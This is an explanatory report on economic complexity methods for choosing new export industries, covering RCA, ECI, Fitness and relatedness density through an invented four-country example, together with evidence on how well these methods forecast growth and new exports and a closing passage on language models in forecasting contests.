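Computing hardly limits a ministry that is choosing a few industries, so extra computing power is worth little to it.

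AI helps most with scattered facts that somebody has recorded and is willing to share. Hayek objected that statistics lump unlike things together. A language model can read the contracts, complaints and inspection reports themselves, so the planner no longer has to rely only on totals. That would have helped with Proton's contract, but not with spotting Intel's search for a factory site.

AI helps only partly with know-how, and much of the benefit goes to firms. It can record and explain steps that people can describe or that cameras and sensors can capture, but Hyundai's welders would still have had to practise.

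AI helps least with facts that don't exist yet. It can suggest which products to try and make each trial cheaper to design, but someone still has to build the factory or raise the fish. In the invented export example, choosing products with a 35% chance of success instead of 25% cut the average number of attempts per success from four to about three. An AI adviser's value here depends on how much better its forecasts are than the base rate, the share of such attempts that succeed without its advice.

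## How economic complexity methods recommend new industries

The best-known tools for forecasting which new exports a country could develop come from the field of economic complexity. Its researchers assume that a country's know-how, which can't be observed directly, can be inferred from what it already exports. *The Economic Complexity of the UAE* (Tapia, Bustos and colleagues, 2023) compares products to words in Scrabble and know-how to letters. A player who has spelled many long words must have many letters, and may need only one more to spell certain others. César Hidalgo, one of the field's founders, classes the methods as machine learning. Hidalgo (2022) explains in *The Policy Implications of Economic Complexity* that the part that finds products related to a country's current exports is a recommender system, the technique used to suggest films and purchases.

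### From export records to ones and zeros

Four invented countries each export goods worth 100 million.

| Exports, millions | Coffee | Shirts | Furniture | Car parts | Microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Eastland | 5 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Westland | 25 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Southland | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation starts with revealed comparative advantage:

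RCA_cp = (X_cp / X_c) ÷ (X_p / X)

X_cp is country c's exports of product p, X_c is its total exports, X_p is the world's exports of p, and X is total world exports. Shirts make up 40% of Southland's exports and 22.5% of the world's, so Southland's RCA in shirts is 1.78. Its RCA in furniture is 0.67.

The next step replaces each RCA of at least 1 with a 1 and each lower RCA with a 0, producing a table called M.

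| M | Coffee | Shirts | Furniture | Car parts | Microscopes | Diversity D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eastland | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Westland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Southland | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ubiquity U | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | |

Diversity is the number of products in which a country is competitive, and ubiquity is the number of countries competitive in a product. Converting the trade data to ones and zeros removes a lot of noise, but also information. Southland, for example, gets a 0 for both furniture, which it exports, and microscopes, which it doesn't.

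### How close a new product is

Two products count as close if the same countries tend to be competitive in both. The proximity of products p and q is

φ_pq = Σ_c M_cp M_cq / max(U_p, U_q)

Of the three countries competitive in shirts, two are also competitive in furniture. Both countries competitive in furniture are also competitive in shirts. The formula takes the lower of these proportions, so the proximity is 2/3.

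Relatedness density then measures how much of a product's neighbourhood a country already occupies:

ω_cp = Σ_q M_cq φ_pq / Σ_q φ_pq

Here q runs over all products except p. Furniture has a proximity of 1/2 to coffee, 2/3 to shirts, 2/3 to car parts and 1/2 to microscopes, which add up to 7/3. Southland is competitive in coffee and shirts, whose proximities add up to 7/6, so its density for furniture is 7/6 divided by 7/3, or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.43 for car parts and 0.22 for microscopes.

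### How products and countries get a complexity score

Density says how reachable a product is but not whether it is worth reaching. For that, planners use the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) for countries and the Product Complexity Index (PCI) for products. A country's score K_c is the average score of its products, and a product's score K_p is the average score of the countries competitive in it:

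K_c = (1/D_c) Σ_p M_cp K_p  K_p = (1/U_p) Σ_c M_cp K_c

The definition is circular. Giving every country the same score satisfies the equations, because averaging equal scores leaves them unchanged, but it doesn't rank the countries. The useful solution is the pattern of differences between countries' scores that shrinks least when the averaging is repeated.

For the four countries this pattern is 3, 1, −1 and −3, from Northland down to Southland. Microscopes get 2, the average of Northland's 3 and Eastland's 1. Car parts get 1, furniture 0, shirts −1 and coffee −2. Averaging each country's products then gives 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, half the starting numbers. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector and the factor by which it shrinks, here one half, its eigenvalue. Two other patterns shrink more, to an eighth and a twenty-fourth of their size. Researchers usually rescale the scores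 to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Here we skip that step and use the average of a country's product scores as its ECI.

The mathematics doesn't determine which end is the top, because −3, −1, 1 and 3 would work just as well. *Economic complexity at subnational level* (2026) follows the usual rule of choosing the direction in which more diverse places tend to score higher. That rule fails in this example because the correlation between diversity and the score is exactly zero, so choosing the direction requires knowing that Northland is the rich one.

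A group of physicists in Rome proposed a rival method, the Fitness algorithm. A country's fitness F is the sum of its products' complexities, not the average, and a product's complexity Q falls sharply if any weak country exports it:

F_c = Σ_p M_cp Q_p  Q_p = 1 / Σ_c (M_cp / F_c)

The calculation starts with every F at 1 and rescales F and Q to an average of 1 after each round. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a product's complexity under this method as "determined by the weakest producer".

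In the example, Fitness gives Northland and Southland the same score, because each has two products in mirror-image positions, and gives Eastland and Westland about 2.4 times that score. The example is a partly unfair test of Fitness, which was designed for real trade data, in which rich countries tend to export simple goods as well as advanced ones. Northland is competitive only in the two most complex products. But the example shows that the two methods differ a lot, because ECI depends on what kind of products a country sells, while Fitness also depends on how many.

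### Reading the chart

Planners usually plot the two measures on one chart, with relatedness on the horizontal axis and complexity on the vertical axis. Products at the top left are valuable but far from what the country already makes, while products at the bottom right are easy to move into but add little. Planners look to the top right for products that are fairly high on both measures. A poor country usually has few products there, so it has to trade relatedness against complexity.

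| Southland's options | Relatedness density | Product score | Southland's ECI if it adds the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Car parts | 0.43 | 1 | −0.67 |
| Microscopes | 0.22 | 2 | −0.33 |

A common way to turn the chart into a ranking is to rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 and multiply the two. Furniture scores 1 × 0 = 0, car parts 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37 and microscopes 0 × 1 = 0, so the method recommends car parts for Southland.

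A cautious minister could choose furniture from the same chart. The multiplication also gives zero to both the least related product and the simplest one, so here it could only have chosen car parts. These charts have been in use for more than a decade, but Stojkoski and Hidalgo concede in *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025) that neither theory nor evidence shows that choosing products from them is optimal.

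They also object that the charts use today's complexity scores. Between 1962 and 2016, assembled cars fell from 17th to 208th in complexity out of 817 products, as countries such as Thailand, Morocco and Turkey came to specialise in exporting them. A government that entered the car industry in the late 1980s because of its score would have overestimated the gain and underestimated the competition.

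### The portfolio that needs least effort

In Stojkoski and Hidalgo's alternative, the government chooses the ECI it wants in ten years, and an algorithm finds the set of new products that reaches that target with the least effort.

Effort means the extra RCA a country would need halfway through, after five years, to be on course to be competitive after ten. Their forecasting equation is

log(RCA_10 + 1) = b₁ log(RCA_0 + W + 1) + b₂ log(RCA_0 + 1) + b₃ω + b₄ω̃ + b₀

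RCA_0 is today's value, RCA_10 is the value in ten years, ω is relatedness density, and ω̃ is relative relatedness, which compares the density with the country's own average. The b coefficients come from past trade data. Setting RCA_10 to 1 and solving for W gives the effort each product requires. The algorithm then chooses the set of products with the smallest total W that brings the country's average product score to the target. It uses forecast product scores to account for products, such as cars, that are becoming common.

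Suppose Southland would need an effort of 0.4 for furniture, 1.0 for car parts and 1.6 for microscopes. These numbers are invented, and the product scores are unchanged.

| Target ECI for Southland (now −1.5) | Cheapest portfolio | Total effort | ECI reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | Furniture | 0.4 | −1.00 |
| −0.6 | Furniture and car parts | 1.4 | −0.50 |
| −0.4 | Microscopes | 1.6 | −0.33 |

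Raising the target slightly replaces two plausible industries with one that is far from anything Southland makes. This happens because the score is an average, and Southland has so few products that one very complex product raises it more than two moderately complex ones. A planner should therefore try several targets before trusting a portfolio.

Stojkoski and Hidalgo compared their method with the multiplied ranking, using 2022 export data and a ten-year horizon. The two methods recommended clearly different products. For the same gain in ECI, their method needed slightly fewer products and, on average, about $1 billion less in added exports per country. It also favoured products in which the country already had a fairly high RCA, around 0.8. That makes the advice more realistic but less useful as a source of ideas, because a country with an RCA of 0.8 already has the industry, and its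 ministry has probably heard from its firms.

The researchers also start with a target growth rate and work backwards to the ECI a country would need. Thailand and Mexico had almost the same ECI in 2022, 0.98 and 0.99, and the model projects that both will fall slightly by 2032. It estimates that for incomes to grow 3.5% a year, Thailand would need an ECI of 1.225 and Mexico 1.287. Thailand's list of recommended products begins with electrical capacitors and iron springs and later includes rubber-working machinery. Mexico's begins with metal insulating fittings and 3D-printing machines.

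This step is the weakest because it assumes that raising the index would produce the growth that usually goes with it. Hidalgo himself warned against treating the index this way in a 2022 paper. He compared complexity to a doctor's risk score for heart disease, which combines age, diet and smoking into one number that can predict a heart attack but doesn't cause it.

Stojkoski and Hidalgo caution against using either the charts or their own algorithm to select sectors. They think complexity methods are valuable mainly for challenging sectors that governments chose for worse reasons. Very different countries get the same advice to go into AI, biotech or green energy, whatever they can already do, and a low density is a good reason to question that advice. This is a more modest claim than the lists for Thailand and Mexico suggest, and it is easier to defend. A rough measure is enough to rule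 out microscopes for Southland, but choosing between furniture and car parts depends on the details of the method.

Their algorithm also optimises for one country at a time, so it does not account for many governments crowding into the same products, as Chinese cities did.

### Governments that use the index

The first of the four missions in the *New Industrial Master Plan 2030* (2023), from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, is to "advance economic complexity". The plan reports that Malaysia's ECI peaked in 2013, dipped the next year and then stagnated until 2020, while Thailand and the Philippines narrowed the gap. The priority sectors are aerospace, chemicals, electronics, pharmaceuticals and medical devices. In *New Industrial Master Plan 2030 to advance Malaysia's economic complexity* (2023), an article from the investment agency MIDA, the minister said that only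 two of the top five exports, electronics and chemicals, count as complex. A working group reports on the mission every quarter, according to the ministry's *New Industrial Master Plan 2030 Summary* (2023).

Malaysia uses the index more as a slogan and a yardstick than as a way of choosing products. Stojkoski and Hidalgo describe the mission as a "rallying flag" for coordinating many activities. Malaysia already had policies for all five sectors, so it is hard to say which it would have left out without the index.

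Saudi Arabia's *National Industrial Strategy* uses the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) to measure progress, aiming to raise the country's rank from the high thirties in 2020 to the top 20 by 2030 and the top 15 by 2035. But the Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources chose its 118 priority segments, from more than 200 it studied, based on market attractiveness, the country's chances of succeeding in them and national resilience.

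A target like this depends heavily on who calculates the ranking. Pietronero, Gabrielli and Zaccaria (2019), in *Economic Complexity*, compared two websites that grew out of the original research, one at MIT and one at Harvard. For 2016, the MIT site ranked Saudi Arabia 29th and China 33rd, while the Harvard site ranked them 50th and 18th. Hidalgo also has a commercial interest, as he co-founded the company that develops the Observatory of Economic Complexity, the MIT site's successor and the source of Malaysia's figures.

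The United Arab Emirates has made the most detailed use of these methods, and has used them to get actual recommendations. Tapia and colleagues at Harvard's Growth Lab worked with the country's Ministry of Economy and gave density a large weight when judging feasibility. They identified 63 products and 18 service industries and grouped them into ten themes, including food, metals, financial services and healthcare. They presented the list as a starting point for officials and other interested parties to revise.

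Other users include Armenia, in its industrial strategy, and Mexico, in seeking foreign investment. European regions use relatedness to plan their innovation strategies.

### Does the index measure know-how?

Hidalgo and Hausmann originally presented ECI as a measure of how many productive abilities a country has, and many users still read it as a corrected measure of diversity. Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017), in *Interpreting Economic Complexity*, showed that this is mathematically wrong. ECI is equivalent to a standard algorithm that splits a network into two groups of similar members, and it places countries with similar exports close together on a line. If you multiply each country's diversity by its ECI before rescaling and add up the results, the total is always zero. In the example, 2 × 1.5 + 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.

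They also applied the method to jobs in British local authorities. The index was higher where people earned more, but lower where there was a wider range of industries. It ranked reinsurance and fund management as the most complex industries, and coal mining and coke ovens as the least. In Britain, the index seems to give high scores to whatever London specialises in. In trade data, it may do much the same for rich countries. Advising a poor country to make complex products is therefore partly advising it to export what rich countries export, and it would not always gain from making those products.

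Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025) reply in *The Theory of Economic Complexity* with a model in which each product needs certain abilities and each country has some of them. In the model, ECI rises steadily with a country's average level of ability, even if the researchers assign more than half of the abilities at random. They now agree that ECI does not measure diversity, and argue that it shouldn't, since the most capable economies, such as Switzerland and Singapore, tend to specialise. ECI can therefore sort countries by both similarity and ability if the world works roughly as the model assumes. The researchers found that ECI would not track ability with some other production functions.

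Pietronero and colleagues, who helped create Fitness, think ECI is useless for policy because it ignores diversity. They calculated that if China closed every industry except coalfish, its ECI rank would rise from about 40th to 4th, while its Fitness rank would fall from 1st to 169th. No government would do this, but smaller cuts can also raise ECI. If Westland gave up coffee, its average would rise from −0.5 to 0, even though it made nothing new. Officials with an ECI target could improve their score by neglecting simple industries that employ a lot of people. Stojkoski and Hidalgo acknowledge the general danger that an index can stop being a good measure once governments target it.

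*Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) makes a different criticism, that putting every product on one scale loses information about how products relate to one another. Two products with the same complexity score may need entirely different skills. Density restores some of that information, which is a reason not to use the complexity score alone.

### What trade data leave out

Trade-based complexity indexes use customs data, which cover goods that cross a border but leave out services, goods that a country makes well but sells only at home, and who owns the know-how. In 1999, such an index would have counted skills that belonged largely to Intel as Costa Rica's.

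Re-exports, which are goods that a country imports and sells on, cause similar errors. According to the Malaysian plan, domestic products fell from 93% of the country's exports in 2011 to 65% in 2022. Tapia and colleagues had to combine several sources to separate the Emirates' own exports from re-exports. They used a separate process for services because the trade statistics group services so broadly that their complexity scores are hard to interpret. They also matched company registers with international data to estimate employment in detailed activities. This work is possible in a rich country with a Harvard team, but harder in a country with poor trade records.

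Pietronero and colleagues defend using export data alone. Customs data follow the same categories in every country, whereas an index with a hundred extra variables needs someone to decide how much each one counts. This argument is good when the aim is to compare countries, but weaker when advising a single ministry, which can look at national tax records and ask the country's firms.

### Advice that favours diversified countries

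Density counts the products a country already has, so a country with few products scores low on almost everything. Westland is competitive in everything except microscopes and has a density of 1 for them, compared with Southland's 0.22. The method therefore produces the most promising lists for the countries that least need new industries. De Wettinck, De Bruyne and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development*, found another disadvantage for poor countries in data on 138 economies. The products closest to richer countries' exports combine complexity with good environmental performance more often than those closest to poorer countries' exports.

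One correction is relative relatedness, which subtracts a country's average density from each product's density. This makes countries comparable but doesn't change the order of products within a country, so Southland's nearest option is still furniture.

Hidalgo replies that the research never simply advised countries to target related products, and that when to attempt an unrelated one matters too. Theoretical work suggests that such attempts pay off most at an intermediate stage of development. For low- and middle-complexity countries, Stojkoski and Hidalgo's algorithm does pick less related products than the chart does. Tapia and colleagues also recommended some well-targeted "long jumps" for the Emirates, because few complex products were close to the country's existing exports. But long jumps have low density by definition, so a government that needs one has to choose it largely on other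 evidence, as South Korea did with steel.

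## How well economic complexity forecasts growth and new exports

Complexity methods make two testable predictions. Countries that can make many difficult products should grow faster than their current income suggests, and countries should start exporting products related to their current exports more often than unrelated ones. The first prediction, if it holds, gives planners a reason to pursue complex industries, and the second gives them a reason to trust a method's list of them. Researchers have tested both predictions out of sample, on years or countries that they did not use to train the model.

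### Forecasting a country from its predecessors

The physicists who created the Fitness algorithm forecast growth with the method of analogues, which they borrowed from weather forecasting. Weather forecasters use it by finding past days that resembled today and checking what happened next. The physicists plot each country by its fitness and GDP per person, and look for countries that were near the same point in earlier years. If those countries then grew quickly, the physicists expect this one to do the same.

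*Complexity of products* (2018) describes the procedure. A program repeatedly draws a random set of past cases, with the nearest ones most likely to come up, and averages their growth. The mean of these averages is the forecast, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. A fair test uses only cases from before the forecast date.

With enough draws, the result is a weighted average. Suppose three past countries have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and went on to grow by 5%, 4% and 1% a year. The forecast is then 4.3%. A later version, which Angelini, Gabrielli and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the countries' gross domestic product growth*, also use, mixes in the country's own recent growth:

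forecast = (a/σ_a + b/σ_b) ÷ (1/σ_a + 1/σ_b)

Here a is the forecast from similar countries, b is the country's own growth over the previous period, and σ is the uncertainty of each. If a is 4.3%, and b is 2% and three times as uncertain, the combined forecast is 3.7%.

### A changing lead over the IMF

Growth forecasts based on economic complexity are usually compared with those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose economists publish forecasts for its member countries twice a year. In 2017 Pietronero and colleagues compared five-year forecasts and found an average error of 2.01 percentage points of growth a year for the fitness method and 2.03 for the IMF. Adding each country's recent trend cut the fitness method's error to 1.97. Its errors were therefore 1% to 3% smaller than the IMF's, a difference well within the margin of error. The difference was 13% to 15% on a measure that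 penalises large errors more heavily, so the IMF made more large errors.

A year later, Tacchella, Mazzilli and Pietronero (2018) reported a much larger lead in *A dynamical systems approach to gross domestic product forecasting*. They used the version with recent growth on 169 countries, and its average error was about 25% below the IMF's. In 2019, however, Pietronero and colleagues again called the forecasts only "competitive and slightly better". Ye, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting countries' gross domestic product from patent data*, then compared 223 forecasts for 2008–2013, 2009–2014 and 2010–2015. The fitness method's average error was 2.17 points, 33% below the IMF's 3.22.

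Between the 2017 and 2022 comparisons, the fitness method's error rose slightly, from 2.01 to 2.17, while the IMF's rose from 2.03 to 3.22. The method's lead therefore depends mostly on how badly the IMF did in the years and countries the researchers chose.

Forecasts that assumed normal growth from 2008 to 2015 tended to be too high, because the period included the financial crisis, the uprisings in Egypt and Tunisia, and the start of the war in Ukraine. Ye and colleagues list the 20 countries where their method beat the IMF by the most, and Egypt, Tunisia, Ukraine and Russia are all in the top five. The IMF's average error for Egypt was 4.9 percentage points a year, against 0.4 for their method. Nothing in Egypt's patents or exports predicted the revolution. The method averages past countries, and it was more accurate for Egypt because it forecast less growth than the IMF did.

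Sweden is on the same list, with an average IMF error of 3.3 points a year, which is strangely large for a rich and steady economy. One possible cause is a mismatch in the data, such as comparing IMF figures that include inflation with growth figures that exclude it. If so, part of the 33% doesn't reflect forecasting skill.

### The IMF is easy to beat at five years

The 25% lead is less impressive because the IMF's five-year forecasts are weak. *Overfitting in Judgment-based Economic Forecasts* (Hellwig 2018), a study by an IMF economist, compared the IMF's forecasts with a rule that predicts the same growth for every country, equal to the average across all countries since 1970. The IMF was much more accurate than this rule for the current year. For growth five years ahead, the rule was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

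Hellwig thinks the IMF's economists read too much into each country's recent history. Their five-year growth forecasts for low-income countries would have been more accurate if moved almost halfway towards the average. For example, if the average is 4% and the economist forecasts 8%, a better forecast is about 6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the IMF, because it asks its staff to forecast the most likely outcome if governments carry out their planned policies, and governments often don't.

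*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021), also by IMF researchers, found that the IMF's growth forecasts for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. In up to half of countries, assuming that recent average growth would continue was more accurate.

The method of analogues corrects the same mistake almost automatically, because averaging many past countries pulls every forecast towards a typical result. The important test is therefore whether adding fitness improves a forecast that already uses a country's income. Angelini and colleagues, who include several of Fitness's creators, ran that test on forecasts ending between 2013 and 2017. For forecasts two to four years ahead, the model with the lowest average error used GDP per person, fitness and a version of fitness calculated from patents. From five years ahead, the best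 model used GDP per person alone. The differences between the models were smaller than the random variation in their errors.

Ye and colleagues replaced fitness with a score for how widely other countries cite a country's patents, and got an average error of 2.04 points, about the same as with fitness. The two measures of ability are very different, so the similar errors suggest that most of the accuracy came from income and the averaging of past cases.

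Fitness does improve forecasts for some countries. India and China have been among the hardest to forecast, because few countries at their income level have ever grown so fast. In forecasts four years ahead, the model with income alone greatly underestimated India's growth, and every model that included some form of fitness did better. All the models underestimated China's growth, but the one with three variables came closest.

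In 2017 Pietronero and colleagues also argued that China could expect "some years of fast growth", because its fitness was still high for its income. They were responding to the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, who had warned that China's growth might drop at any time towards the world's normal rate of about 2%. China's official growth stayed at roughly 6% or more until 2019 and has been closer to 5% in recent years. This supports the physicists' forecast only slightly, since they gave no number or date and many economists also expected a gradual slowdown.

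Data smoothing may also have distorted some of these tests. Angelini and colleagues followed the 2018 paper in smoothing the export records, so that one odd year wouldn't make a country appear to lose and regain an industry. Albora, Pietronero and colleagues (2021) warn in *Product Progression* that such smoothing can create false correlations and that forecasters should avoid it. If smoothing uses 2015 data to correct the 2013 records, a forecast made from those records already contains some information from later years.

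The most useful finding for a finance ministry may be that the 2018 model's errors were uncorrelated with the IMF's. Averaging two equally accurate, unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors cuts the typical error by about 29%. The real gain would be smaller, because both the IMF's forecasts and the analogue models tend to overestimate growth, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias.

Even the best of these models makes rough forecasts. A model that is off by two percentage points a year might forecast that incomes will rise by 22% over five years when they actually rise by 10%.

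### Poor countries are the hardest to forecast

The method of analogues works only if countries that start near the same point move in the same direction. In some regions of the chart of fitness and income they do, and the physicists call these regions laminar, after smooth flow in a liquid. In the chaotic regions, countries that start together end up far apart. *On the predictability of growth*, a World Bank paper by Cristelli, Tacchella and colleagues, turned this distinction into a rule for when to trust a forecast.

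*Predictability of Complex Systems* divides the countries on the chart into four groups. Rich countries and emerging industrial economies are in the laminar region. The chaotic region contains poor countries stuck at low fitness and countries that depend on natural resources, whose growth follows commodity prices and other shocks.

In the 2017 comparison, the average error was 1.81 points in the laminar region and 2.26 points, about 25% larger, in the chaotic region, which contains the countries with the least industry. Recent growth rates narrowed the gap, with errors of 1.94 and 2.08. The IMF's forecasts were also better in the laminar region, so the countries in the chaotic region seem to be harder to forecast themselves. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with patents.

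Angelini and colleagues write that fitness forecasts are less accurate for developed countries than for developing ones, which appears to contradict this. Both could be true, because "developing" covers fast-growing manufacturers, which are fairly easy to forecast, as well as oil exporters and the poorest countries, which aren't. The second group matters more to a ministry in a country like Nigeria.

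### Forecasting new exports

A growth forecast doesn't show which industry to support. Product Progression tests whether machine learning models can predict which products a country will start to export. Albora and colleagues used trade records for 169 countries and 5,040 products from 1996 to 2018. They trained several kinds of model on the data up to 2013, then scored the models' forecasts for 2018.

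Forecasting a country's whole export basket is easy because baskets change slowly, so a model can get a high score by predicting no change. A country that was competitive in a product in 1996 had a 64% chance of still being competitive in it five years later, and a country that wasn't competitive had about a 95% chance of still not being competitive.

Albora and colleagues therefore focused on activations. They counted a product as a possible activation only if the country's RCA had been below 0.25 in every year up to 2013, and as an actual one if the RCA reached 1 by 2018. This excludes products that hover around the threshold and makes the task much harder.

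The benchmark was the simplest rule available, ranking a country's possible products by their RCA in 2013. Even among products a country barely exports, an RCA of 0.2 is a better sign than zero because someone there already makes the product.

The best model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about what a country exports. In one tree for electronic valves and tubes, the first question is about chromium, which manufacturers use in cathode-ray tubes to reduce X-ray leaks. In 994 of the 1,006 cases where a country did not export valves and tubes, it did not export chromium either. Trees can learn from missing exports like this, whereas relatedness density only adds up the products that a country has. Trees can also learn from coincidences, and Albora and colleagues note that a later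 question in the same tree, about goat skins, looks like one.

At first the models did poorly on activations, apparently because they learned to recognise each country and predict its past exports again. The researchers then split the 169 countries into 13 groups and forecast each group with a model trained only on the other 12. This raised XGBoost's top-ten precision by more than 10% but made random forest, another tree-based model, worse.

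### Many times better than chance and mostly wrong

Top-ten precision takes the ten new products forecast as most likely for each country and measures the share that the country went on to export competitively, averaged over all countries. Of the scores, it comes closest to measuring how accurate a list of products would be if a ministry asked for one.

| Method | Top-ten precision | Correct products in a list of ten | Compared with chance |
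|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.006 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Ranking by 2013 RCA | 0.039 | 0.39 | 6 times |
| Random forest | 0.053 | 0.53 | 9 times |
| XGBoost | 0.058 | 0.58 | 9 times |

The figures for random choice come from the base rate, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong forecasts. Of 411,991 possible activations, 2,561 happened, which is 0.62%, or about one in 161. The average country had some 2,440 products it could have started to export competitively, and it did so with 15.

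This is why a very good model can still be wrong most of the time. Doing nine times better than chance is a real achievement, but random guesses would be right only 0.62% of the time, so the model's predictions are right less than 6% of the time. To be right half the time, a model would have to do about 80 times better than chance.

The gain over the simple rule is also small in absolute terms. XGBoost made 1,690 recommendations, ten for each of 169 countries, and about 98 were correct, compared with about 66 for the ranking by RCA. The difference is roughly 32 new exports, or one for every five countries.

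The same model classified 97.8% of all cases correctly, which is worse than the 99.4% that a model that always answered "no" would have scored. A vendor could still cite the 97.8% to make the model look much better, so a ministry buying such a system should ask for its top-ten precision and the base rate, and ignore its accuracy.

The model's rejections also deserve suspicion, although Stojkoski and Hidalgo see challenging weak choices as the main use of complexity methods. At the cutoff that best balanced its errors, XGBoost predicted only 203 of the 2,561 activations. A government that had forbidden every product the model rejected would have ruled out 92% of the new exports that appeared. A rejected product had a 0.58% chance of appearing, close to the 0.62% for all products.

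A planner would be safer rejecting only the lowest-scoring products. A randomly chosen product that became a new export had a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is accurate enough to justify asking a sector's supporters for more evidence, but not to justify a refusal.

Products with higher scores appeared more often, so a planner can treat the list as a ranking of possible new exports, each of them unlikely. For example, Bhutan exported no electrical transformers until 2016, but the model had already scored them far above the country's average using data from 2012. Albora and colleagues chose this example because the prediction was correct, while about 94% of the top-ten recommendations did not appear as exports.

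In a separate test, the researchers trained the models on data up to 2008 and checked the forecasts against each of the next ten years. Precision rose over that decade because countries developed some of the predicted products late. Part of the rise must come from the base rate, since a country also has more time to develop a product that the model picked by luck.

### The product space against a simple rule

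Most governments that use complexity methods use relatedness density, not XGBoost. *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning* (Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2021) tested relatedness density on data from 2007 to 2018, again forecasting five years ahead and training on other countries.

Density did worse than the ranking by RCA. Among the 1,000 new exports ranked most likely worldwide, the RCA ranking was right more than twice as often as the product space, the standard network of related products. The product space did only slightly better than a network that linked products at random. Among each country's top ten, the product space clearly beat the random network but did no better than the RCA ranking.

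A random network can do well because density is higher for diversified countries whatever the links between products, and those countries also develop more new exports. It can therefore correctly identify Germany as a likelier source of new products than Chad, but this doesn't help either country choose which products to develop.

The weakness is that researchers have to estimate how closely related 5,000 products are, which makes about 12.5 million pairs, using data from only about 170 countries. Many pairs look related because a few countries happen to export both products. Grouping products into broader categories reduces this noise but produces advice that a ministry could have guessed.

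A country's current exports still help predict its future ones, as the idea of relatedness holds. Without that link, XGBoost could not have been right 350% more often than the product space among the top 1,000 forecasts. A new map of products, built from the patterns such models learn, was right 259% more often. The map also shows planners which products are close together, so they can question it more easily than they could thousands of decision trees.

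Both tests of new exports call for some caution because they come from the Rome group, which has a long-running dispute with the researchers who developed the product space. But critics could rerun the tests, which use public trade data and a benchmark that anyone can calculate. Before paying for a complexity study, a ministry can rank its products by RCA in a spreadsheet and ask the consultants to show that their list predicts new exports better.

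### Forecasting a product and deciding whether to support it

Even if a model predicted new exports accurately, a planner would still not know which ones to support. The model estimates how likely a country is to start exporting a product, but the planner needs to know how much more likely that would become with support, and what the product would be worth.

The difference can reverse the ranking. In this invented example, each product would cost 10 million to support and would be worth 100 million to Southland if it succeeded.

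| Product | Chance without support | Chance with support | Expected benefit of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 40% | 45% | 5 million |
| Car parts | 5% | 25% | 20 million |
| Microscopes | 1% | 2% | 1 million |

Southland's furniture makers will probably export even without support, so a perfect forecaster would rank furniture first. A ministry that followed the forecast and supported furniture would lose 5 million on average. Only car parts would repay the support, and nothing in the forecast shows this.

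Scores from real models are even harder to interpret because the models are trained on data from a period when governments were already intervening. If many countries subsidised solar panels, a model will rate solar panels as a likely new export for similar countries. Its score then combines how easy the panels are to make with how much governments favour them.

Low precision is similarly ambiguous, because a forecast can fail either when a country tried to make a product and couldn't or when nobody tried. If firms attempted one in five of the products on XGBoost's lists and 29% of the attempts succeeded, the precision would be 5.8%. It would also be 5.8% if firms attempted every product and almost all the attempts failed. Trade records can't distinguish these cases, even though the lists would be good advice in the first and bad advice in the second.

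The test also counts products that a country gained nothing from. RCA is a ratio of shares, so it can rise for one product because the country's other exports fall. If Southland's coffee harvest failed completely, its RCA in furniture would rise from 0.67 to 1.17 with no increase in furniture exports. A forecast would also count as correct if a large enough subsidy pushed a loss-making product over the threshold.

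Albora and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is unusual in economics. They quote Susan Athey, who wrote that economists typically give up accurate prediction to get an unbiased estimate of what causes what. They argue that this lets rival models pile up without anyone finding out which are wrong. The product space's poor performance supports this view, since governments had used it for years. But Albora and colleagues also recommend their scores for "investment design and industrial planning", where the first question is one of cause and effect.

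Forecasts can help researchers estimate roughly how a subsidised industry would have done without the subsidy. To do this, researchers can compare products that had the same forecast score, with and without support. If the supported products became exports much more often, the support probably worked. The comparison would overstate the effect of the support where officials had good information that the model lacked, because they would have picked the better prospects among products with equal scores.

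## Machines against human judges at forecasting and picking firms

A trade-data model can only rank products, but a ministry can ask a language model almost any question about the future, such as whether Vietnam will raise its steel tariff by June or whether a factory will still be open in three years. Several contests now compare language models' forecasts with those of skilled people, nearly always on questions whose answers are known within months.

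### Forecasting contests in 2026

These contests usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2024, language models forecast less accurately than people. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's contest, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) scored 0.096, the general public 0.121 and the best language model 0.136, where lower is better, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still described an open debate about when AI would match top forecasters.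 The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1 to 2.

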